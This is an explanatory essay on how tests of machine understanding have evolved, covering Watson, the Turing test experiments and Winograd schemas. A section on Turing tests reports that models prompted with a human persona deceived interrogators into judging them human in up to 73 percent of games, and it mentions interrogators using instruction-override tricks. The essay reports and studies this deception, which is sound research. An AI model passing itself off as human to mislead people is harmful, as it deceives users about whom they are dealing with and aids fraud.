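# How the criteria for machine understanding have changed since 2011, and what they predict about AI safety

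## What a criterion of understanding is and how it differs from a test

A criterion of understanding is a condition that someone thinks a system must meet to count as understanding language or a subject. People have proposed such conditions for machines since at least 1950, when the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested that a computer able to pass for human in conversation should count as intelligent. Since 2011, computers have met many of these conditions. Critics have usually replied that either the condition or the test for it was too weak.

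### Watson on *Jeopardy!*

In February 2011 a room-sized IBM computer called Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600 (Markoff, 2011, *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*). The show's clues are statements, often containing a pun, and contestants must first work out what a clue is asking for. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the IBM team's account of the project, gives an example from a category called Rhyme Time: "It's where Pele stores his ball." The answer is "soccer locker".

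Watson broke a clue like that into parts, produced many candidate answers and ran many separate scoring programs over them. Each component attached a confidence to its output, and a machine-learning method combined these into one figure that determined whether Watson buzzed. Much of the engineering went into handling the wording of the clues, according to *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026), which tries 41 years of *Jeopardy!* on a single free model running locally. IBM had to build separate components to classify the question, parse the sentence and catch the wordplay.

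IBM claimed in a 2010 promotion that "Watson understands natural language with all its ambiguity and complexity," a line quoted in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* Skeptics pointed in particular to Watson's mistake on a clue in the category U.S. Cities, which asked for the city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago, but Watson put "Toronto", followed by five question marks. Boris Katz of MIT, whose parsing system (START) IBM had drawn on, said in MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011) that such mistakes showed Watson was not capable of anything like human cognition.

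The Toronto answer is weaker evidence than it looks. David Ferrucci, who led the project, told Markoff that in the data on past games, categories with titles like "U.S. Cities" often had answers that were not U.S. cities, so Watson gave the title little weight. Watson had very low confidence in its answer, bet only $947, and answered only because the final round requires every player to. Still, a person could doubt Toronto from the category title alone, without statistics about past games.

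The philosopher John Searle's objection would have applied even if Watson had played flawlessly. In a passage that Warthen reproduced in *Just FYI*, Searle wrote that the symbols "are meaningless to Watson, which understands nothing". Ferrucci claimed less than IBM's promotion had. "My goal was to simply solve a task," he told Discover in *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy*.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

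Katz and Searle both denied that Watson understood, but they were denying different things. A proposed criterion may be a claim about what understanding is, what counts as evidence of it, or what a particular task measures. An objection to one of these claims may not apply to the others.

In 1980, Searle argued against the claim about what understanding is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lays out his argument in three steps. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs the program understands Chinese. But Searle, who knows no Chinese, could sit in a room with the program written out as an English instruction book, match symbols to symbols, and pass out perfect answers without understanding a word. So running the program is not enough. The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system in the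 room, and the whole system (Searle, the book, the scratch paper) may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorize the book and do it all in his head, and he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger.

A criterion can fail as a definition and still be good evidence, just as a fever is evidence of an infection but does not define one. The "other minds" reply to Searle relies on this distinction. People credit one another with understanding because of how they behave, so it is odd to reject the same evidence when it comes from a machine. Anyone Searle has convinced will not accept any test score, however high, as settling whether a computer understands. For everyone else, test results are evidence, and how strong that evidence is depends on the test.

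The claim about measurement is the most modest of the three, and it is where Watson's victory was easiest to challenge on ordinary grounds. The game rewards speed on the buzzer, betting and luck as well as question answering. When its confidence was high, Watson could buzz in as little as 10 milliseconds, and Markoff reported that it buzzed first on 24 of the 30 clues in one round. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match that a few games would be too small a sample to give a statistically meaningful measure of how well Watson answered questions. Their own target excluded betting and luck and required the system to attempt about 70 percent of the questions and get more than 80 percent of those right, in three seconds or less.

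### Language models, and a test that went wrong

Engineers assembled Watson from parts they had designed for particular jobs. The dispute since then has centered on language models, which engineers build quite differently. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that learns to predict text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layers of the network then adjust each list based on the tokens around it, so that "bat" loses its association with animals if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training shows the network enormous amounts of text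 and adjusts its numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, give answers that human raters prefer and, more recently, work through a problem in writing before answering.

This procedure is defined without reference to understanding. Keller and Eisenmann argue that people who conclude from this that it cannot produce understanding are mistaken about what optimization can produce. The training objective alone does not show whether a model understands, so researchers use tests.

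Nearly all of these are proxy tests, meaning tasks used as evidence of an ability that they do not measure directly. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) gives an example of how a proxy can fail. In one benchmark, the task is to choose which of two statements is consistent with a short argument. In a sample question, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote and that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose the rights of citizenship for life, and the statements are "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human performance on the benchmark.

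Then one research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict which statement was correct. The words didn't guarantee the right answer on any single item, but they predicted it often enough to raise the score over a whole dataset. When the researchers altered the data so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to about chance. BERT had been using a shortcut, a regularity in a test that lets a system answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure.

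The benchmark lacked construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Construct validity depends partly on who is taking the test. People do not usually notice that "not" appears more often in one kind of answer, so a person who scores well has probably followed the argument. A network trained on billions of words can pick up such patterns without anyone planning it. The collapse of BERT's score removes the reason for thinking that BERT could follow arguments, though it does not prove that BERT could never do so.

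Mitchell and Krakauer go further. They suggest that for the largest models any such test may contain correlations, too subtle for people to spot, that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. That may be true, but using it to dismiss every good score would make tests pointless, since no result could ever be evidence that a model understands. The BERT case is convincing because researchers identified the shortcut, removed it and found that the score dropped. Mitchell and Krakauer seem aware of the difficulty, since they ask whether it would still make sense to call the correlations "spurious" if they gave a model abilities equivalent to human understanding.

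### Why researchers disagree, and why it might matter

Of the 480 active researchers in natural language processing who responded to a 2022 survey, 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49 percent disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer cite the result as a sign of how sharply the field had split. But the question was about what is possible in principle, and respondents had to decide for themselves what "nontrivial" meant, so two researchers with identical beliefs about how the models worked could have answered differently.

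Those who credited the models with understanding pointed to their fluent conversation, high scores on language benchmarks, and continued improvement with size. Their opponents held that a system with no experience of the world learns the form of language without its meaning, as when a model uses the word "tickle" without ever having felt one. On this view, people who saw understanding in the output were falling for the Eliza effect, the human habit of reading a mind into anything that talks, named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s. Mitchell and Krakauer leaned toward the skeptics. They described human understanding as resting on concepts, compact mental models of cause and effect that let people generalize from few examples and reason about things that did not happen. They judged that the language models of early 2023 mostly lacked such abilities.

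In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) attributes much of the disagreement over whether machines understand to people using different criteria. Some look for competent behavior, some for the right kind of internal processes, and some for grounding, a connection between words and the things in the world they are about. A model can do well by one of these criteria and badly by another. Even judged by behavior alone, the results are mixed, since AI systems have solved research-level mathematics problems and also asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Nguyen's account explains why more data has not settled the disagreement. But the disagreement is not merely about words, because we can still ask which criterion, if any, helps predict what a system will do next.

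Mitchell and Krakauer write that how well machines understand the world affects how far people can trust them to drive cars, diagnose diseases, care for the elderly or teach children. They treat brittleness, the tendency to make unpredictable errors and to fail when conditions change, as a key sign that understanding is missing. A system that relies on correlations does well as long as they hold, and its users may get no warning before they stop holding. Watson's quiz victory, for example, did not predict how it would do in a clinic. IBM later took it into medicine, where, according to Quanta Magazine, one study found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". It is hard to say whether a lack of understanding was the cause, since much else can go wrong in such a project. Mitchell and Krakauer argue that understanding and reliability are linked, but they do not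 measure the link.

### Capability, propensity and two statistics

Trust in a model depends on its propensities as well as its reliability. A propensity is what a model tends to do without being asked, whereas a capability is what it can do when given a task. A model that writes a convincing liar into a novel at the user's request shows a capability, but a tendency to lie to the user about its own work would be a propensity. Nearly all tests of understanding measure capabilities, because they set a task and score the result.

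Two abilities, situational awareness and deception, matter especially for safety. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. Deception, in the functional sense, is misleading output that serves the system's goal if the receiver believes it, whether or not the system intends to deceive.

Researchers often use two kinds of numbers to check whether a criterion predicts either of these. The first, Spearman correlation, measures how closely two rankings agree. Suppose one test ranks five models, from best to worst, A, B, C, D, E, and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The calculation squares the difference between each model's two ranks and adds up the squares. Four models differ by one place and C doesn't differ, so the sum is 4. With n models and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)),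 which here is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings tend to give values near 0. Two random rankings of five models would reach 0.8 or higher about one time in fifteen, so a correlation that high could be due to chance. A high correlation also doesn't show why the rankings agree, since larger models might simply do better on both tests.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates two kinds of case. It is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true case than to a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Suppose a lie detector scores two lies at 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest statements at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or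 about 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and 0.5 is chance. In this example, any threshold low enough to catch both lies also flags the honest statement scored 0.6.

The same reading applies to Watson's confidence scores. Ferrucci and colleagues imagined two systems that would each get 40 percent of questions right if they answered all of them. One was always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones (an AUROC of 1), so it would get 80 percent right if it answered only the half it was most confident about. The other system's confidence was unrelated to whether its answers were right (an AUROC of 0.5), so it would stay at 40 percent however few questions it answered.

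## Passing for human in conversation

Turing's 1950 proposal begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether the interrogator would be wrong as often in this version as in the original. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) uses that comparison as the pass mark. Most modern versions drop the round with the man and the woman. A machine and a person both claim to be human, and the machine passes if interrogators identify the person no more often than they would by guessing.

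Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that average interrogators, given five minutes, would be right at most 70 percent of the time. This figure later caused confusion. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that it was a forecast about machines around the year 2000, separate from the criterion.

Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he never offered a proof that a machine that won his game would be thinking. But his paper suggests an argument for it. Like the "other minds" reply to Searle, the argument starts from the premise that people judge one another's thinking by behavior. Typed conversation can reach almost any subject, so an interrogator who may ask anything can test for whatever abilities thinking involves. If interrogators still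 cannot tell the machine from the person, they have the same evidence of thinking for both, and it would be arbitrary to conclude that only the person thinks.

Searle would reject that conclusion no matter how well the machine talked. A more practical doubt is that the freedom to ask anything helps little unless the interrogators use it well. Turing seems to have pictured something like an oral examination. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan.

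### Eugene Goostman and the ELIZA effect

In 2014, the organizers of an event marking 60 years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. They took their pass mark from Turing's forecast, so a program could pass even if interrogators identified it correctly 70 percent of the time. Temtsin and colleagues object that this treats a prediction as a criterion. They also object to the chatbot's persona, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, because judges may have excused replies from a foreign child that they would have found suspicious in an adult.

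A five-minute conversation with non-expert judges is a weak test. Turing is partly responsible, since he said in a 1952 radio discussion that the jury "should not be expert about machines". Such judges are prone to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read understanding into a program's replies. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, matched patterns in what the user typed and returned stock replies like a psychotherapist's, and some users reacted as if it were one. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a conversation in which the user pretended to be Hamlet. Near the end, ELIZA repeated an earlier remark that happened to fit what had just come up, and the user, who supplied all the insight in the exchange, saw the play in a new way.

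Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that six common criticisms of the test, including the complaint that people are easily fooled, are unfair to Turing and come largely from Weizenbaum's reinterpretation of it. Anyone who runs the test still needs to know how much of a machine's score comes from credulous judges, and one way to find out is to enter ELIZA as a contestant.

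### The Jones and Bergen experiments

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), visitors to a public website chatted with a single partner for up to five minutes and then said whether it was a person. OpenAI's GPT-4 convinced them it was in 49.7 percent of games with the best set of instructions, but in only 6 percent with the worst. Real people convinced them 66 percent of the time. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, managed 22 percent, slightly better than any version of the older GPT-3.5, partly because some visitors thought it was too bad to be a modern AI. The 30 percent pass mark used in 2014 is therefore not far above ELIZA's score.

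Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), with 500 paid participants and preregistered hypotheses. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 percent, ELIZA 22 percent and actual people 67 percent. Because a score near 50 percent could mean that interrogators were guessing, Jones and Bergen counted it as a pass only if interrogators in the same experiment could identify ELIZA as a machine, which they did. GPT-4 still scored well below actual people, and not significantly better than GPT-3.5, a much weaker model on most other tests.

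An interrogator who talks to only one partner has to compare it with their memory of how people talk. The three-party version lets the interrogator compare the machine with a person directly. Jones and Bergen first released results from this version in 2025. Their final report, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), analyzed 1,023 five-minute games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Interrogators talked to a person and a machine at once on a split screen, then said which was the person. The table gives the percentage of games in which they chose the machine.

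| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators chose it as the human over the real person in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen think this happened because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than most of the actual people did. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had been coached to play the same character.

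### What the persona changed

Even without the persona, the models had instructions to take part in a Turing test and convince the interrogator that they were human. This basic prompt also included the rules and some recent news. The persona added a character to play, a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

That description doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36 to 73 percent. The network was the same in both conditions, so GPT-4.5 could have understood just as much without the persona. Jones and Bergen reply that every system needs instructions of some kind. This is fair if the question is whether a machine can pass, but it doesn't show that the score measures understanding. Without the persona, GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA, and hardly anyone would say that those two understand language equally well.

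The interrogators' questions help explain this. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. Only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators gave reasons for a verdict, they most often cited the style of the writing, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something, so a model that showed all its knowledge would have revealed that it was an AI. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for overriding a model's instructions, though they may just have been more skilled.

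The argument that a machine can think because it converses like a person fails because it relies on the interrogators to test for thinking. They could have asked the witnesses about anything, but they mostly made small talk. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models won by making mistakes as a person would.

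### Skeptical judges and longer games

Rapaport thinks it is a mistake to speak of "the" Turing test, because the result depends on who is judging. A credulous judge has an ordinary conversation, notices nothing odd and takes the machine to be intelligent. An incredulous judge knows what intelligence is supposed to involve and probes for what is missing. Rapaport holds that language models pass with credulous judges but fail with incredulous ones, and he lists eighteen things an incredulous judge should look for, including planning, revising beliefs and caring whether a statement is true. Parts of the list quickly became outdated. For example, he says that models lack initiative and can only react, which is hard to maintain now that they carry out long tasks as agents. He acknowledges that models may already do some of what he says they cannot.

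His main conclusion doesn't depend on the list. Passing shows that people will treat a machine as intelligent, which he thinks matters more in practice than whether it "really" is. He gives the example of a Google search for the actor David Alan Grier, which returned an AI summary that confused the actor with a professor of the same name. Anyone who accepts such a summary without checking is acting as a credulous judge, and passing a Turing test doesn't make a machine trustworthy.

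Other critics accept the test but say that nobody has run it properly. Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit, included the game between a man and a woman as a benchmark, and excluded computer scientists and philosophers from the games with the machine. In 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo, only one participant mistook it for the human. Participants took more than five minutes on average, which suggests that short limits had helped the machines in other studies. But GPT-4-Turbo was an old model by the time they revised the paper in August 2026, and the result doesn't show how its successors would do.

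Two newer results suggest the opposite. Jones and Bergen ran 396 further 15-minute games, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the person 59 percent of the time, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish with no time limit. They expected it to fail because its training data would have contained much less Finnish than English. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

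The Finnish judges took colloquial language as the mark of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in only 2 of them. ChatGPT 5.2 had written its own persona. When the researchers described the experiment to it and asked for a suitable prompt, it proposed a young Finnish adult who types fast on a phone, forgets details and avoids lists. Bergen had said that models could seem human but were less able to work out what that would take, yet ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have worked it out.

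The Finnish games tested the model less thoroughly than their length suggests. They lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but every participant both asked and answered questions, and each judge asked only about five on average. The software also matched the length of the model's answers to the human's, which removed one possible clue. With 33 decided verdicts, the result is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35 to 67 percent.

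Differences between human and machine conversation also appear to remain, even if people miss them in text chats. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) used language models as judges. Given pairs of written dialogues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 picked the one between two humans about 78 percent of the time. Speech is harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly labeled 84 percent of spoken dialogues that involved a machine, but they were suspicious in general and correctly labeled only 70 percent of the purely human ones. Imitating a particular person to that person's friends is harder still. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to attempt this using ten years of one author's messages. The author's friends and colleagues picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, a result that cannot be distinguished from chance.

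None of these experiments had expert judges talk with a current model for several hours. Jones and Bergen suggest both longer games and expert judges as next steps, though demanding them now invites the charge of moving the goalposts. Expertise might not help, since interrogators who said they knew more about language models did better in the 2023 experiment but not in the later ones.

### Deception on instruction

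Whatever the Turing test shows about understanding, it directly measures a machine's ability to deceive, in the functional sense. The machine has to make a person believe that it is human, and its score is how often it succeeds. Jones and Bergen call the test a direct measure of this ability, and Jones described it to UC San Diego as "a game about lying for the models."

The models posed as human because researchers told them to. Jones and Bergen note that a language model with no prompt at all would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it was an AI. A win rate of 73 percent therefore measures capability, not the propensity to mislead people without instructions, which needs different tests.

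The capability still matters because fraudsters can write instructions too. A developer who had tried GPT-4.5 with only the basic prompt might have concluded that it could not reliably pass for human, but it could when the prompt included a short description of a shy young person. The participants also knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and their only task was to identify it. Jones and Bergen made a similar point about their 2024 results, which they regard as a likely lower bound on how often such deception would work on people who have no reason to suspect it.

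## Answering questions that seem to need common sense

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thought a machine shouldn't have to pretend to be a person to show that it can think. In 2010 he proposed replacing the Turing test with a set of two-choice questions about what pronouns refer to. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, added that conversation makes evasion easy. A chatbot can respond to a hard question with a joke, and two judges who read the same transcript may disagree about whether it understood. A machine can't use a joke to get past a two-choice question, and marking the answers takes no expertise.

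### The rules for a Winograd schema

The most famous question is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big ..." If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators.

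The two sentences in each schema must differ by only a word or two, and both must contain a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either of two people or things. The difference in wording must change which one the pronoun refers to. Both sentences should also read so naturally that people barely notice the ambiguity.

Two more conditions exclude easy tricks. The first rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", because pills can't be pregnant, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. The second rules out "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Levesque and his co-designers suggested replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They wanted schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that a program couldn't find the answer by searching a large body of text for associations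 between words.

A program that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair, and that answer is right for only one of them. For example, a program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun answers "the suitcase" for both trophy sentences, which is wrong with "big" and right with "small". Because the test includes only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, such a program has exactly a 50 percent chance of getting any question right. On a test of 50 questions, the length the designers suggested, it would get 45 or more right about twice in a billion attempts.

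Levesque and colleagues concluded that a program could beat guessing only by working out what was going on in the sentence. It would need to know, for example, that a thing fails to fit in a container when the thing is too big or the container too small. Using such background knowledge, which the sentence doesn't state, is what they meant by thinking. They claimed that a program that passed would very probably be doing something that counts as thinking when people do it, but they left open whether the program would really be thinking. They expected success to come from programs with written-out knowledge of space, time, emotions and other subjects, but they were willing to accept statistics drawn from large bodies of text if those worked better.

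### How a language model answers one

Statistical methods worked better. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used language models to calculate which version was more probable. For the trophy question, they compared a sentence ending "because the trophy is too big" with one ending "because the suitcase is too big".

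The model gives each word in a phrase a probability based on the words before it, and the probability of the phrase is the product of these probabilities. Trinh and Le usually got better results by scoring only the words after the candidate. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | "is" | "too" | "big" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the trophy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
| the suitcase | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

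The sentence with "the trophy" is four times as probable as the one with "the suitcase", and the whole difference comes from the word "big". If the sentence ended in "small", a good model would give that word a higher probability after "the suitcase", so the answer would change.

Scoring the whole sentence can give the wrong answer because the total includes the probability of the candidate itself. Suppose a model gives "the suitcase" five times the probability of "the trophy" after "because", while the later words are four times as likely with "the trophy". The suitcase's total is then 1.25 times the trophy's, and the model gets the question wrong. Its preference for "the suitcase" is the same whether the later word is "big" or "small", so, like the nearest-noun rule, it can't help over a full set of pairs. One of Trinh and Le's models scored 53.8 percent on the schemas when they counted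 whole sentences and 56.4 percent when they counted only the words after the candidate.

A combination of 14 models got 63.7 percent, compared with 52.8 percent for the best earlier system. Trinh and Le also looked for the words that most influenced the models' choices. In 97 of the 133 questions they checked, the word that distinguishes the two sentences was among the top two. They took this as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". It does show that the models often responded to the right word, which no fixed rule does. But a system that knew 27 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 64 percent.

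### From near chance to 90 percent in three years

The challenge ran as a competition only once, at an AI conference in 2016. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) reports that six systems entered and none got past the first round. Instead of schemas, that round used 60 pronoun questions from sources such as children's books, which were easier to collect because they didn't have to come in pairs. The best system answered 58 percent correctly. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), most of the others relied on written-out knowledge that covered only the examples the organizers had already published, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

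The later scores in this table are for a standard set of 273 schema sentences.

| Date | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry, on 60 related questions | 58 |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's 14 language models | 63.7 |
| May 2019 | BERT with extra training on pronoun questions | 72.5 |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa with extra training on WinoGrande | 90.1 |
| | People, in two separate studies | 92.1 and 96.5 |

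Researchers trained the 2019 systems first on general text, then on questions resembling the test. Davis and Morgenstern had seen no point in training a program on Winograd schemas, because the schemas were meant to test programs that could already work out what pronouns refer to.

Some of the schemas were also easier than they should have been. Researchers labeled 37 of the 273 sentences as solvable by association, a figure repeated in *Back to Square One* (2021). In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to "get it repaired". People talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. But those 37 can't account for RoBERTa's score of 90.1 percent. A program that got all of them right and guessed the rest would score about 57 percent. RoBERTa must have answered at least 209 of the other 236 correctly.

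*Back to Square One* attributes the apparent progress to overly lenient scoring, giveaways that remained in the questions, and knowledge and reasoning that had leaked in from the enormous training data. Correcting for these problems lowered scores significantly. The last explanation is a criticism only if the models had seen the questions themselves, or something close to them. A model that had learned from text that big things don't fit into small ones would have learned what the test was meant to check for.

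### WinoGrande

The system that reached 90.1 percent came from researchers who doubted what such scores meant. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that people who write test questions repeat themselves without noticing, which leaves patterns that a network can exploit. They paid online workers to write about 77,000 questions in pairs, and had other workers check each one. About 53,000 passed. The researchers then ran a filter called AFLite to remove questions with hidden patterns:

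1. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discarded those, and used the network to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers.
2. They trained 64 very simple classifiers to predict the correct answers from these numbers. Each classifier learned from a random 10,000 questions and predicted the answers to the others.
3. They scored each question by the share of predictions that were right. They then removed up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, provided that the share was at least 75 percent.
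4. They repeated the second and third steps until fewer than 500 questions qualified for removal.

WinoGrande removed a question about a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so a program could work out that "them" means the balls by matching the two words, without knowing anything about monkeys. Matching positive words doesn't help with a question that WinoGrande kept, in which Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, "so he had less time to get ready for school".

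Only 12,282 of WinoGrande's problems passed the filter. The usual figure of 44,000 includes nearly 32,000 rejected problems, which Sakaguchi and colleagues released as extra training material. On test problems that passed the filter, people scored 94.0 percent and RoBERTa scored 79.1 percent. RoBERTa reached that score after training that included the rejected problems. When trained only on problems that passed, it scored no better than chance.

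The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, so about a third of the surviving questions had no partner, and the guarantee against fixed rules no longer held for them. It also removed easy questions regardless of why they were easy. An answer might be predictable from RoBERTa's numbers because of a pattern in the wording, or because RoBERTa had correctly worked out what the pronoun meant. Removing a question for the second reason makes the test harder without making it more valid. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raises the concern that filtering by model can make a test harder but unfair.

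WinoGrande remained difficult for models for about two years. According to Kocijan and colleagues, work from 2021 brought near-human performance on all benchmarks of this type. By then, researchers had also used WinoGrande to train models for the original Winograd schemas, the test it was meant to improve on. RoBERTa scored 90.1 percent on the original schemas after training on WinoGrande, compared with 83.1 percent after training on an older dataset. Training on WinoGrande also raised its score on choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event from 86.4 to 90.6 percent. Sakaguchi and colleagues said they couldn't tell how much of this improvement came from common sense and how much came from patterns that the datasets shared.

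### The designers' verdict

Davis and Morgenstern helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, whose lead author, Vid Kocijan, had been the graduate student behind the 72.5 percent system. The paper identified two assumptions that had failed: that schemas would be easy to write, and that it would be easy to tell whether a schema met the conditions.

The "Google-proof" condition caused the most trouble, because nobody had specified which body of text to search or what kind of statistic counted. The designers had been thinking of the number of results Google returned for a phrase, which they now called "much too simple a notion". Some schemas failed the condition even by that standard. In one, Joe has sold his house, bought another nearby, and "will be moving out of it on Thursday." A search for the phrase about moving out of an old house gave 481,000 results, and the phrase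 about a new house gave two. Language models go far beyond counting phrases, because they predict each word from all the text around it or before it. The designers had aimed the condition at the statistical methods of 2011, and the models of 2019 were much more powerful.

Davis could write about three schemas an hour, and many promising ideas failed. He and his colleagues tried "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", with "worthless" as the alternative to "foolish", but dropped it because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". As a result, the collection stayed small. A hundred questions are enough to distinguish a program that guesses from a person who gets 95 percent right, but not to cover everything that people know about everyday life.

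The designers concluded that success on Winograd schemas can't stand in for commonsense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence", as several colleagues had warned them. They pointed out that models which chose the right answer often couldn't give or even recognize the right explanation. Explanations are reasonable to check, but the original test didn't require them. The designers had wanted schemas that people could answer without noticing that they had reasoned. Their other evidence was that language models still gave nonsensical answers to many commonsense questions. That was true in 2022, but it doesn't show that later models lack common sense.

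### Textual entailment, GLUE and SuperGLUE

Other researchers tried to test understanding with a wider range of tasks. Many of these were forms of textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if a news report says that Norway's most famous painting, "The Scream" by Edvard Munch, was recovered on Saturday, it follows that Munch painted "The Scream". But if Time Warner is the world's largest media and internet company, it doesn't follow that Time Warner is the world's largest company.

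The usual instructions for judging entailment said that a conclusion follows if a typical reader would infer that it was most likely true. Levesque and colleagues found this too vague. A reader would certainly infer that the recovered painting was worth more than $1,000, though the sentence doesn't strictly entail it. They had designed the Winograd schemas partly to avoid having to define entailment.

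In 2018, Wang, Singh and colleagues brought nine tasks together in *GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation). They reasoned that useful language technology shouldn't be limited to one task or one type of text. They included tasks with little training data to favor systems that could apply what they had learned elsewhere. One of the nine tasks was a version of the Winograd schemas, rewritten as entailment questions.

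When GLUE came out in April 2018, the best system scored 69 out of 100. OpenAI's first GPT model reached 72.8 in June and BERT reached 80.5 in October, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* Sam Bowman, one of GLUE's designers, had expected progress to take much longer. He and a student added human scores for comparison in February 2019, and a Microsoft system beat those scores within a few months.

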